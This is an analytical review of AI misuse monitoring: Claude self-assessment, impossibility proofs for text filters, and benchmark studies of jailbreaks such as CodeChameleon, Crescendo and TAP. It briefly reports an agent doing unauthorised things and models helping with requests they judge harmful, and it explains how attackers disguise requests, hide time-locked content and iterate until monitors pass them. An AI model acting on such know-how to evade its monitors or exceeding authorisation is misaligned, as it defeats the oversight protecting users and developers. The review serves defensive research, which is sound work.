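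*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) points out that, for models that process images and text, adding a safety question to a cached conversation is a different computation from running a fresh safety prompt about the same content. The model processed the cached conversation in order to answer it, before the safety question was added, and the stored results can't change afterwards. A separate monitor can receive its instructions first and take them into account as it processes every sentence.

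The paper also warns that the software must continue the conversation's position numbering for the added tokens and give them access to the whole cache. Otherwise, the model still produces a plausible verdict, but it may be based on the wrong information.

### How Anthropic trained and tested it

Anthropic trained Claude for this in two stages, according to 凤凰网. First, a more capable teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments using the full safety rules, and Claude learned to imitate them. This training excluded the rest of each conversation so that Claude would not also learn to imitate the misuse. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using a valid format, correctly identifying violations and their category and subcategory, reporting refusals correctly, and giving a priority close to the teacher's.

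On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of high-priority conversations. The higher figure for serious cases is reassuring, since a monitor that missed mostly minor violations would still be very useful.

The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it may differ from the true detection rate. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80 of 100 real cases of misuse and raises no false alarms. Self-assessment catches about 62 of those 80. It might catch all of the other 20 or none, so its true detection rate could be from 62% to 82%. If both monitors tend to miss the same cases, which is likely when one model learns from another, the true rate is probably towards the lower end. 凤凰网 lists this among the method's limits, because Claude can't learn to recognise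 what its teacher model misses.

The 1% false-positive rate would mean about 10,000 wrong flags per million harmless conversations, twenty times as many as all the flags from the production cascade. If 400 conversations in a million were harmful, only about 3% of the flags would be correct. Anthropic makes this manageable by grouping the flags by organisation each night and sending accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. An innocent customer with 50 conversations a day and an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag in each would get three or more flags on about one day in 70. An account that used all 50 conversations for misuse would get about 39 flags that day.

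Wrong flags are rarely independent, however. For example, a security tester's conversations may all look like attacks. Anthropic can note in the instruction that the customer has permission to look for weaknesses in a particular system, and Claude then ignores work on that system but still flags attacks on others. This gives Claude information about the user that no request or answer contains.

### Larger models and unfamiliar harms

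Zhang and colleagues are optimistic mainly because the monitor improves whenever the guarded model does. In tests on four sizes of model, 凤凰网 reports, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The 96% is higher than the 78% for Claude Fable 5, so the two figures probably come from different test sets. The trend still suggests that self-assessment would be a poor choice for a small model.

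Evidence from outside Anthropic also favours general models over specialised monitors. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested commercial monitoring systems on eleven categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. Some of the specialised systems caught almost nothing when a user asked a harmful question directly or used a new kind of jailbreak. Asking a general model whether the question was harmful worked much better. Those general models were separate from the model being guarded, so the result supports using a capable model as the monitor but doesn't show that it has to be the one that wrote the answer.

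To test self-assessment on unfamiliar kinds of harm, Anthropic removed all examples of cyber attacks or of fraud from the self-assessment training data. Detection of the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. A probe trained on fixed labels would probably do worse, since it can learn what counts as harm only from its training examples. But fraud was not new to Claude, because its earlier training data covered it. The result shows that Claude can apply what it learned earlier to a new task, though an attack of a kind that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

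### What it found in use

Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In the worst case 凤凰网 describes, it detected more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude to write scripts for large-scale investment and romance scams. It also detected attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases where Claude, working as an agent, had done things the user had not authorised.

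These discoveries are more convincing than the 78% because they don't depend on another classifier being right. They also show a benefit of asking an open question, since a monitor built to look for weapons information can't be expected to report a romance scam. The cases can't show how much misuse the other monitors caught that self-assessment missed, so they support adding self-assessment to those monitors but are little evidence for replacing them.

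### Can a model that was persuaded judge itself?

Self-assessment relies on the judgment of a model that has just been persuaded to help. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that even a weak external monitor is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model. For example, if a bakery's rival convinces its AI assistant that she is the owner, the assistant may give her the recipe and then report that the owner asked for her own recipe.

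External monitors are less isolated than they can seem. An exchange classifier also receives the rival's story as input and may be misled by it. But she can't easily observe how the classifier responds, whereas every answer she gets from the assistant helps her find a story that works on it.

There is some evidence that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still help with it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions that it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large more than half. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, describes the same gap in agents whose awareness of harm is "present but suppressed during execution". Three defences reduced misuse by restoring that awareness. In one set of tests, they cut the success rate of misuse with the agent GUI-Owl-1.5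 from 48.6% to between 4.6% and 6.9%, with only a small loss of usefulness. If a model can help with a request that it judges harmful, it might well reply honestly when asked afterwards whether its answer was harmful.

However, neither study asked a model to judge a conversation that had just persuaded it. In the phone study, an external detector had the best balance of cost, applicability and performance of the defences, which lends some support to O'Shei's view.

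The most direct evidence is a test in which Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened. According to 凤凰网, this lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked without it still did. The explanation given is that attackers can see which messages were blocked and keep rewording them until one gets through. This serious weakness means attackers can find prompts that produce a harmful answer that the self-assessment doesn't flag.

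Anthropic responds by running self-assessment in the background, so an attacker who gets an answer doesn't learn whether Claude also reported her and can't use the verdict to improve her next attempt. This should help, but it doesn't make the assessment harder to fool. A group that keeps losing accounts will still eventually learn something about how it was detected, though much more slowly.

Probes are less exposed to this problem because they read the model's activations instead of asking it for an assessment. A persuasive story that gets the model to excuse its answer fools a probe only if it also changes the activations enough to lower the score. Both methods still depend on the guarded model, and a model that had learned to deceive its users could also give false assessments. 凤凰网 lists this limit alongside the teacher's blind spots.

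## The case that filtering text cannot be enough

Every monitor described so far misses some attacks, and some theorists argue that building better monitors, the usual response, will never be enough. They try to prove that any filter that reads only text must sometimes be wrong, however well its developers train it. Most of the disagreement is about whether the assumptions in their proofs describe real systems.

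### Judging a text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of rule that a filter might enforce. A syntactic rule restricts the text itself, such as a ban on certain words. A semantic rule restricts what the text means, such as a ban on revealing the honey cake recipe in any form. They argue that no filter can fully enforce semantic rules, and give two proofs.

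The first proof is about computer programs, which models often write. It uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose the bakery had a filter that could always tell whether a program would ever print the recipe. If someone added a line that prints the recipe to the end of a program that otherwise doesn't, the new program would print it only if the original finishes running. The filter could therefore be used to tell whether the original finishes. No algorithm can determine that for every program, so the filter cannot exist.

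Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory. It also rules out only filters that are always right. A filter that blocks every program it cannot verify would never let a forbidden one through, although it would block many harmless ones. The theorem also has little bearing on ordinary prose, since anyone can understand a cake recipe by reading it, without running a program. In *Position*, a later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) conclude that no algorithm can "universally determine the permissibility of text", which goes further than the proof does.

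The second proof covers texts of limited length, so it applies to real systems. It assumes that the model can follow instructions to disguise its answer in a reversible way, and that the filter doesn't know which disguises the user can undo. It also requires the filter to treat a disguised text as forbidden if the original is forbidden and the user can recover it. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n, and P the set of texts that the filter permits. Then

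P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

so the filter has to forbid everything or permit everything.

Suppose instead that the filter permits "We open at nine" and forbids the recipe. Some reversible code turns the recipe into "We open at nine". The user might know that code, so the sentence might be an encoded copy of the recipe, and the filter must forbid the sentence too. The same argument applies to every other text the filter permits.

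The argument is weak because it depends on what a sentence might mean. If the rival baker already knows that "We open at nine" stands for this exact recipe, she doesn't need the assistant. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real attackers usually can't plan around particular answers in advance, and would need a general-purpose disguise such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a developer can block. The proof also ignores probability. If one in a million messages saying "We open at nine" were code, a filter that permitted the sentence would be right 999,999 times out of a million. A developer may be satisfied with a very low error rate, even though the theorem rules out certainty.

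The paper shows that even a filter with only two permitted answers can leak one bit of information per answer. Extracting a 1,000-character recipe, at eight bits per character, would take 8,000 answers. This is possible in principle, but the bakery might notice so many requests.

### A monitor with less time than the model

In the second proof, the user can undo a disguise that the filter has no information about. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on input filters without assuming a shared secret. It assumes instead that the filter runs much faster than the model, which is realistic for a monitor that checks all traffic.

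They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that takes little time to make but a set amount of computation to open. The standard version starts with a number r, squares it t times, and keeps only the remainder after division by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 1,000,000, the result is 9. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can use a shortcut and get the same result with only four squarings. For large n, cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do all million squarings one after another, and that using more computers wouldn't help. (With n = 77 anybody could find the primes, but real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits.)

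The theorem starts with any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests. It states that there exist a model and a source of harmful requests such that

- the harmful requests get the model to give harmful answers
- the model almost always responds normally to the innocent requests
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the two kinds of request apart.

The proof hides a locked request inside innocent-looking text. The model has enough time to unlock it, but the filter doesn't. The filter also can't detect the lock, because until the hidden part is unlocked, it looks like the random variation found in any set of requests.

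Lecture notes from MIT (2026) make "much faster" precise by giving the model a running time of t and each filter t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the model takes a trillion steps, ε = 0.5 gives the filter a million steps and ε = 0.9 gives it about 63 billion. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, concludes that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability. The theorem rules out filters that fall further and further behind as models do more computation. It doesn't cover a monitor that always gets, say, a tenth of the model's running time, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion.

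The theorem also shows only that a vulnerable model exists. The model in the proof checks every message for a hidden puzzle and follows whatever instructions it finds inside, which the bakery's assistant presumably doesn't do. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone who filters a model without access to its internals needs a filter that works for every possible model. That argument is good when a regulator is dealing with a company's secret model, but less convincing when a developer trained the model and can test it for such behaviour, although testing might miss it.

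They also warn against dismissing contrived weaknesses. In 2016, thieves took over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts (programs that manage digital money) by using a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical edge case.

A much simpler attack has already worked on real products. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Jaiden Fairoze and other researchers disguised forbidden requests so that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could decode them but their filters couldn't. This shows that attackers can exploit a filter that is less capable than its model. But the researchers used no real cryptography, and a somewhat more capable filter could decode the same requests, whereas the theorem is about disguises that no fast filter could detect.

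### Answers whose harm is hard to compute

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters. For every model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Letting the filter read the request doesn't help, because in the formal proof the model adds the harmful content by itself.

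This result relies on an unusual definition of harm, although it sounds stronger than the input theorem. The input theorem works with any definition of harmful behaviour, whereas the output theorem's proof constructs the measure of harm together with the model. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, and calculating it may take vastly longer than either of them runs. Ball and colleagues compare it to nature "evaluating" an answer after somebody has acted on it. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients.

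They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise, and the case for judging the answer rests on this kind of harm. The theorem is therefore more relevant to answers that contain locked content or have consequences nobody can foresee.

A locked answer would put the monitor at a disadvantage because opening it takes time more than computing power. The monitor might have a second before the customer notices a delay, while the rival baker could leave her laptop running for a day, which is 86,400 times as long. She would still need a model that can and will lock its answers this way.

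In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) interpret the output theorem as describing a covert channel. The model's answer contains a hidden message that the measure of harm can read but the filter can't. They argue that such a model violates their basic requirement that a system behave properly when nobody is attacking it.

They also prove a more positive result about a system in which a "creative" part proposes answers and a "boring" part accepts or rejects them. The whole system is reliable and secure if each part does its own job reliably and securely. They expect the boring part to be about as complex as the creative one. The result supports putting a filter around a model, but it assumes the filter is secure, which Ball and colleagues doubt.

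| Theorem | What the filter reads | Main assumption | Filters that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, programs | A program | Unlimited memory | Any that always give the right verdict |
| Glukhov and colleagues, answers | The answer | The user can undo a disguise unknown to the filter | Any that permit some texts and forbid others |
| Ball and colleagues, requests | The request | The filter runs much faster than the model | Any with this time limit |
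| Ball and colleagues, answers | The request and answer | Harm takes too long to compute | Any efficient filter |

### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

The theorems of Ball and colleagues depend on certain problems being hard to solve, and several well-known assumptions about hardness were refuted in October 2026. One was the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof, described in Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted standard assumptions about two other problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, but lowered the exponents in the running times only from 2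 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

The theorems in this section use none of these assumptions. Ball and colleagues need time-lock puzzles for their two main theorems. They also prove versions in which the model works with the attacker, and these need only encryption or one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Glukhov and colleagues don't assume that any problem is computationally hard.

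A fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would break most encryption, which would weaken these assumptions. The new algorithm takes less than exponential time, but it isn't known to be that fast, and whether P equals NP remains open. The standard time-lock puzzle also depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, for which methods that take less than exponential time already existed. The theorems therefore still hold, but their assumptions are unproven, as was the widely used hypothesis that the new algorithm disproved.

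Quantum computers are a clearer threat to the standard puzzle. They could find the prime factors efficiently, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains for RSA encryption. Anyone with the factors can use the shortcut. Cryptographers have proposed other time-lock puzzles that might resist quantum computers. In 2025, Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof would work with every kind of time-lock puzzle.

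### From possible attacks to actual ones

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by one of its scientists, Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) bases the proof on Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements cannot be proved within a given set of rules. Vassilev criticises earlier results, including those of Glukhov and colleagues, for relying on strong assumptions, and says his own is much more general.

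However, the proof doesn't support the announcement. It shows that a guardrail can't verify that every program printing a certain prompt is longer than some length, but a guardrail can block the prompt without verifying this. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no attack would get past it, so the claim can't be true of all guardrails. It may be true of all useful ones, but the proof doesn't show that.

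In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested whether there is a limit to how far filtering can reduce harmful answers. They put filters around several models and let the filters make more and more queries before choosing an answer. The rate of harmful answers fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. They call the remaining rate a "harm floor".

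This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit, because the filters used keywords and other simple rules, and the grader used keywords too. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, the measured rate could stay near 2% even with a perfect filter. The experiment shows that giving a crude filter more queries has diminishing returns, which is useful to know but can be explained without a theorem.

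Another experiment had the opposite result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against attackers who wanted a model's secret instructions. A filter that searched each answer for known secret values leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. In theory, any reversible disguise would defeat this filter. The result also depends on how the test defined a leak, because a grader that searched for the same values could miss a disguised secret too. And a list of secrets is much easier to write than a list of every dangerous sentence about weapons. Still, a provably imperfect filter can work very well against the attacks people actually try.

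### Which assumption each reply rejects

The input theorem assumes a speed gap between the filter and the model, which a developer can avoid by using a monitor as capable as the model it guards. This doesn't get around the output theorem, where the filter may already be stronger than the model, or the proof about disguised answers, where the filter lacks information rather than ability. Ball and colleagues object that a monitor this capable, if it could be trusted, could replace the model. But a monitor only has to give a verdict, so a developer can make it far more cautious than an assistant that has to be helpful.

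The larger problem is computation, which a second model of the same size could double. A cascade uses less, but the input theorem applies to a lightweight first stage that screens requests, and a harmful request disguised well enough to pass it never reaches the capable monitor.

Glukhov and colleagues' strict result about answers assumes that the monitor doesn't know the disguise. They accept that it wouldn't apply to a monitor that sees the request as well as the answer. An exchange classifier sees both, so it can use a code given in the conversation to decode the paint-mixing guide. This fails if the code was never in the conversation, for instance because an attacker planted it in the training data. It also doesn't stop a user from combining harmless answers from separate conversations.

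The argument assumes that the filter sees only text, so it doesn't cover a filter that also uses signals from inside the model. Ball and colleagues favour this reply themselves, and argue in their 2026 paper that auditors should have access to a model's internals. A model has to unlock a hidden request before it can obey it, so its activations might reveal what the text concealed. To do a million squarings, a chat model would probably also have to write them out or run a program, and a monitor could check for either.

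No theorem guarantees that using a model's internal signals would work. Glukhov and colleagues left these signals out because they expect them to be imperfect indicators that attackers can fool. Researchers have also shown how to plant backdoors in models that are as hard to detect as modern encryption is to break, according to SoS-VO's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. That work mostly covers relatively simple models, but it suggests that access to a model's internals may not be enough to find a backdoor.

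The most practical reply is that the theorems are right but a filter doesn't have to stop every attack. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating misuse as a security problem, using access controls and, where certainty matters most, a short list of pre-approved answers. The bakery could guarantee that its assistant never leaks the recipe by letting it send only ten approved messages, but customers might then find it too limited to be useful.

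NIST quotes Vassilev as saying the aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Suppose one disguise in 1,000 gets past the monitor, and the developer closes an account after ten flagged attempts. An attacker would need about 100 accounts on average to find one that works. That would put off most people, though not a determined group with money. Once someone finds a working disguise, others can copy it with almost no effort, so the protection also depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

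## Which signals survive rewording and new attacks

The impossibility proofs show that some attack will get past a text filter. Only experiments can show which filters fail first when people reword a request or invent a new attack, and many experiments count detections misleadingly.

Xin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of requests and answers. They collected 417 harmful prompts, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and tested ten kinds of attack against six filters. All six filters judged the requests, and five also judged the answers. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the models it attacked, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are old. It is still unusually useful because it reports separate detection rates for requests and answers under the same attacks.

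Two of the attacks gave opposite results. CodeChameleon presents the request as a programming task, with the harmful question scrambled inside the code. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns, building on the model's answers. The table shows the results on GPT-4 Turbo with Llama Guard as the filter, as shares of all attempts.

| Attack | Succeeded with no filter | Request flagged | Answer flagged | Neither flagged |
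|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 54% | 39% | 77% | 21% |
| Crescendo | 32% | 96% | 14% | 4% |

Roughly speaking, checking the answer works better than checking the request when the request is disguised, but worse against gradual persuasion. This table appears to support both conclusions but supports only the second.

### Counting attacks that had already failed

The detection rates in the table include attempts that produced no harmful answer. Crescendo failed about two thirds of the time, and a filter should let harmless answers through. The 14% is therefore not the share of harmful answers that Llama Guard caught.

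By the table's figures, Llama Guard caught at most 14 of every 32 harmful answers, or 44%, even if every answer it flagged was harmful. It missed 4% of the requests, so even if all of those belonged to successful attacks, it caught the requests behind at least 28 of every 32 harmful answers, or 88%. Crescendo was therefore easier to catch from the request, perhaps because the request has become explicit by the last turn.

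For CodeChameleon, the same arithmetic doesn't show whether Llama Guard caught more of the successful attacks from the request or from the answer, because the possible ranges overlap. It could have caught 0% to 72% from the request and 57% to 100% from the answer. In at least 23% of all attempts, it also flagged an answer that the grader had counted as a failure. Some of those answers were probably partly harmful, since the grader rates answers from 1 to 10 and seems to count only a 10 as a success.

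Xin and colleagues also give results for successful attacks alone, though only for Mistral-7B, a small open model, and without Crescendo. The next table shows the share of successful attacks that each filter flagged. It leaves out four attacks whose published counts contradict each other.

| Attack | Llama Guard, request | Llama Guard, answer | OpenAI filter, request | OpenAI filter, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
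| CodeChameleon | 57% | 98% | 7% | 69% |
| ReNeLLM | 88% | 93% | 38% | 65% |
| TAP | 88% | 70% | 71% | 35% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |

ReNeLLM rewords the request and places it inside another task, such as filling in a table. TAP has a language model write many versions of a request and build on the promising ones. The adaptive attack combines a fixed template with a string of tokens found by automated search.

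Both filters were much better at catching CodeChameleon from the answer than from the request. CodeChameleon scrambles the question to hide it from the filter, but the model still answers in a form the filter can recognise.

TAP gave the opposite result, probably because its requests keep the harmful aim in readable English and rely on a pretext. An example from PAIR, a related attack, shows how this can make the answer harder to judge. The request says outright that an organisation wants to favour able-bodied job applicants over disabled ones, and asks for a publicity campaign. The answer is a plan called "Efficiency for Excellence", written in bland public-relations language. OpenAI's filter caught the request, which names the discrimination much more plainly than the answer does.

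So the side that the attack leaves unchanged is easier to judge, but the choice of side matters much less with a better filter. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which only had to say whether a text described harmful behaviour, flagged every successful CodeChameleon attack from either the request or the answer. For TAP, it flagged 99% from the request and 96% from the answer. Much of the gap between requests and answers therefore seems to come from weak filters rather than from information missing on one side. However, o3 cost about one cent per check and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts.

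Counting failed attacks also undermines the paper's conclusion that jailbreaks which succeed against safer models are harder to detect. That conclusion is based on more attempts passing the filters when the target is a safer model such as Llama-2-7B. But the AutoDAN attack succeeded on 17% of attempts against Llama-2-7B and 98% against Mistral-7B, so many more of Llama's answers were harmless and should have passed.

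### Do the two checks miss the same attacks?

A second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses. Against CodeChameleon on GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard missed 61% of the requests and 23% of the answers. If those misses were independent, the share that got past both would be

0.61 × 0.23 ≈ 0.14

or 14%. The actual figure was 21%. Nearly all the attempts that got past the answer check had also got past the request check, which suggests that the request check was almost useless as a backup.

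Failed attacks again explain much of this. When the scrambling confuses the model, the request looks like an odd programming exercise and the answer contains nothing harmful, so both checks let the attempt through. The answer check, at least, is right to do so. On Mistral-7B, 20 of every 100 CodeChameleon attempts passed both checks, but only one of those 20 was a successful attack. The answer check caught 41 of the 42 successful attacks, so the request check could add at most one more.

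The request and answer checks tended to miss the same TAP attacks. Llama Guard missed 12% of successful TAP attacks when checking the request and 30% when checking the answer. If those misses were independent, about 4% of the attacks would have passed both checks, but 8% did. Using both checks still helped considerably, catching 92% of the successful attacks, compared with 70% for the answer check alone.

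### Filters that react to anything strange

Meta's PromptGuard, one of the filters in the study, flagged nearly every attack at the request stage, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tried, which would be true of any set of filters that included PromptGuard. The conclusion still holds because of o3, which can at least tell most harmless prompts from harmful ones.

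| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI filter | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

These false-positive rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts were written to resemble the harmful ones. For example, a question about how bomb technology has evolved is paired with one about how to make a bomb. Many of the false positives were historical questions containing words such as "bomb" or "Nazi", so even the filters built on language models responded partly to vocabulary.

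GradSafe uses a signal from inside a model. It pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how training on that reply would change the model's most safety-relevant parameters. Harmful requests tend to produce a recognisable pattern of changes. GradSafe caught 97% of the plain harmful requests, but on GPT-4 Turbo it caught none of the requests from CodeChameleon, 3% of those from ReNeLLM and 10% of those from DrAttack, which breaks a request into fragments.

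An internal signal can therefore be as fragile as a list of forbidden words. GradSafe took its signal from a separate Llama-2 model, which may never have decoded the request in the scrambled code. A probe on the guarded model should do better here, because that model has to decode the request to answer it.

### Attackers who test their answers first

Xin and colleagues also ran one small test in which the attacker took the filter into account, unlike in the attacks described so far. Against Mistral-7B with no filter, TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time. OpenAI's filter cut this to 28.4%. When they changed TAP to keep going until the answer was harmful and also passed the filter, its success rate rose to 88.3%.

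The attacker needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0. The paper presents this as evidence that filters meaningfully increase the effort an attack takes. That interpretation is generous, because a program can run one or two extra rounds in very little time.

The result also weakens one of the main arguments for judging the answer, that the attacker doesn't write it. If the rival baker can see which answers the monitor blocks, she can keep rephrasing her request until the assistant happens to produce one that passes. A deployed system can make this much harder by closing accounts after repeated flags or by keeping the verdict secret. The test also used only one fairly weak filter, and there was no matching test of an attacker who optimised only the request, so it can't show whether judging the request or judging the answer holds up better against this kind of attack.

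### Fluent requests against input-side defences

The August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues covered only requests. Its attacks work through meaning, using role-play, invented characters and hypothetical scenarios, and read like ordinary English. The researchers took 100 of these prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord, and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before examining the data, they wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what the results should look like if that assumption is false, a practice more studies should adopt.

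With no defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The average success rate was 13.3%. With the five defences that work on single messages, the average ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%, so none made much difference overall.

The reasons were mostly as predicted. The perplexity filter looks for improbable text. It flagged nothing in 3,000 checks at five different thresholds and missed 346 successful jailbreaks. Erase-and-check looks for a harmful request with something added to the end. Its results were the same whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, because the harm was not in any particular part. Semantic smoothing rewords the request but keeps its meaning, so an attack that works through its meaning survives. Attacks succeeded against it 16.0% of the time on average, the highest rate for any of the five defences.

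Pratap and colleagues also argue that defences can backfire. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, more attacks succeeded than with no defence. The largest increase was on Phi-4, where SmoothLLM's random typos raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38%.

This part is less convincing. Five of the 11 increases involve perplexity filtering or erase-and-check, which as designed can only block a request or let it through unchanged. Neither could make a model more likely to comply, yet under erase-and-check the success rate on a DeepSeek model rose from 0% to 11%. Chance, a difference in how the tests ran, or something else must be able to move these figures by about ten points, and a 14-point rise is not much larger than that. The same doubt applies to most of the improvements, but Granite's drop from 56% to 28% is too big to dismiss easily. It came from a defence that masks 30%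 of the words and has the model fill the gaps. With the same defence, Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 36%.

The sixth defence monitors conversations. After each turn i it updates a running total of suspicion:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

ℓᵢ is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than normal conversation, and negative if it looks more normal. The system stops the conversation when G reaches a threshold. If the rival baker asks four polite questions and each scores −1, G stays at zero no matter how much of the recipe she has collected.

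Of 6,000 four-turn conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor flagged 306 of those, or 12%. The other conversations appear to have been failed attacks. The monitor flagged 15% of them, which the paper counts as false alarms. If they were attacks, many of those alarms were justified, and the 15% does not measure how often the monitor would flag an honest user.

The 12% is far below the 96% of Crescendo requests that Llama Guard flagged. One likely reason is that Crescendo ends with an open request for something harmful, while these attacks were polite throughout. Another is that a simple keyword scorer rated half of the audit's conversations and a language model rated the other half, and the published figure combines them. A capable model reading the whole conversation might do far better than 12%.

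The audit is strong evidence against looking for oddities in the text. It is only weak evidence against judging what a request means, because none of the six defences centres on a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests in many wordings.

### Attacks kept out of the training data

Sharma and colleagues tested trained classifiers on unfamiliar attacks. They built 5,681 prompts meant to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, using disguises and rewordings kept out of the training data. Some of the jailbreaks were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers. The researchers discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This removed most failed attacks, which complicate the results of Xin and colleagues.

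Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and adding an input classifier and an output classifier raised that to 95%. No single disguise or rewording got answers to all ten questions.

This is the best evidence that monitors can generalise beyond the tricks in their training data. Nearly 300 attempts still succeeded, however, and the 95% may be slightly too high. The researchers set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their collection of jailbreaks, within limits on false positives, and that collection may have included the attacks they kept out of training.

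The output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. An appendix to the paper gives two explanations. The first is that the researchers applied the new disguises only to the questions, so the answers could still look much like the ones in the output classifier's training data. This is the main argument for judging answers, and it held up in practice, but it also made the test easier for the output classifier. A fair test would need new disguises for the answers too.

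The second explanation is that the unfamiliar jailbreaks were more likely to damage the model's answers, and damaged answers look suspicious. An assistant given a strange format might produce a recipe full of odd spellings and broken sentences, which a monitor could flag without understanding the content. That advantage would disappear against a jailbreak that left the answers intact. It is unclear how much of the result each explanation accounts for, so the result is only moderate evidence that answers are the more durable signal.

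Among the input classifiers, larger models lost less accuracy on the unfamiliar attacks than smaller ones. This fits the results for o3. Larger classifiers may be more likely to work out what a request means instead of relying on what known attacks look like. Training on more kinds of disguise also generally helped both input and output classifiers.

### General models and specialised guards

These results raise the question of whether a developer should train a specialised monitor or just ask a capable general model. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argued firmly for general models. Its title refers to the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat systems built around human expertise. It concluded that none of the five commercial systems it tested was reliable enough for high-stakes use. Some had learned to recognise jailbreaks instead of harm, and flagged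 a jailbreak template even when the request inside it was for a hot chocolate recipe.

That fairly described the products on sale in early 2025, but the gap has since narrowed. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a follow-up benchmark, tested 33 monitoring systems from 17 developers. On plainly worded content, the best specialised monitor was Qwen3Guard, an open model from Zhao and colleagues, which caught 94.9% of harmful requests and 95.8% of harmful answers. The general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and 94.6%, and took several times as long. Qwen3Guard also flagged none of the 300 harmless examples, although a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1%.

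Requests and answers are about equally easy to judge when nobody disguises anything, but differences appear under attack. On four collections of jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2% of harmful requests. Ministral 3B, a much smaller general model, caught 74.4%, down from 92.9% on plain requests, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.7% to 29.3%.

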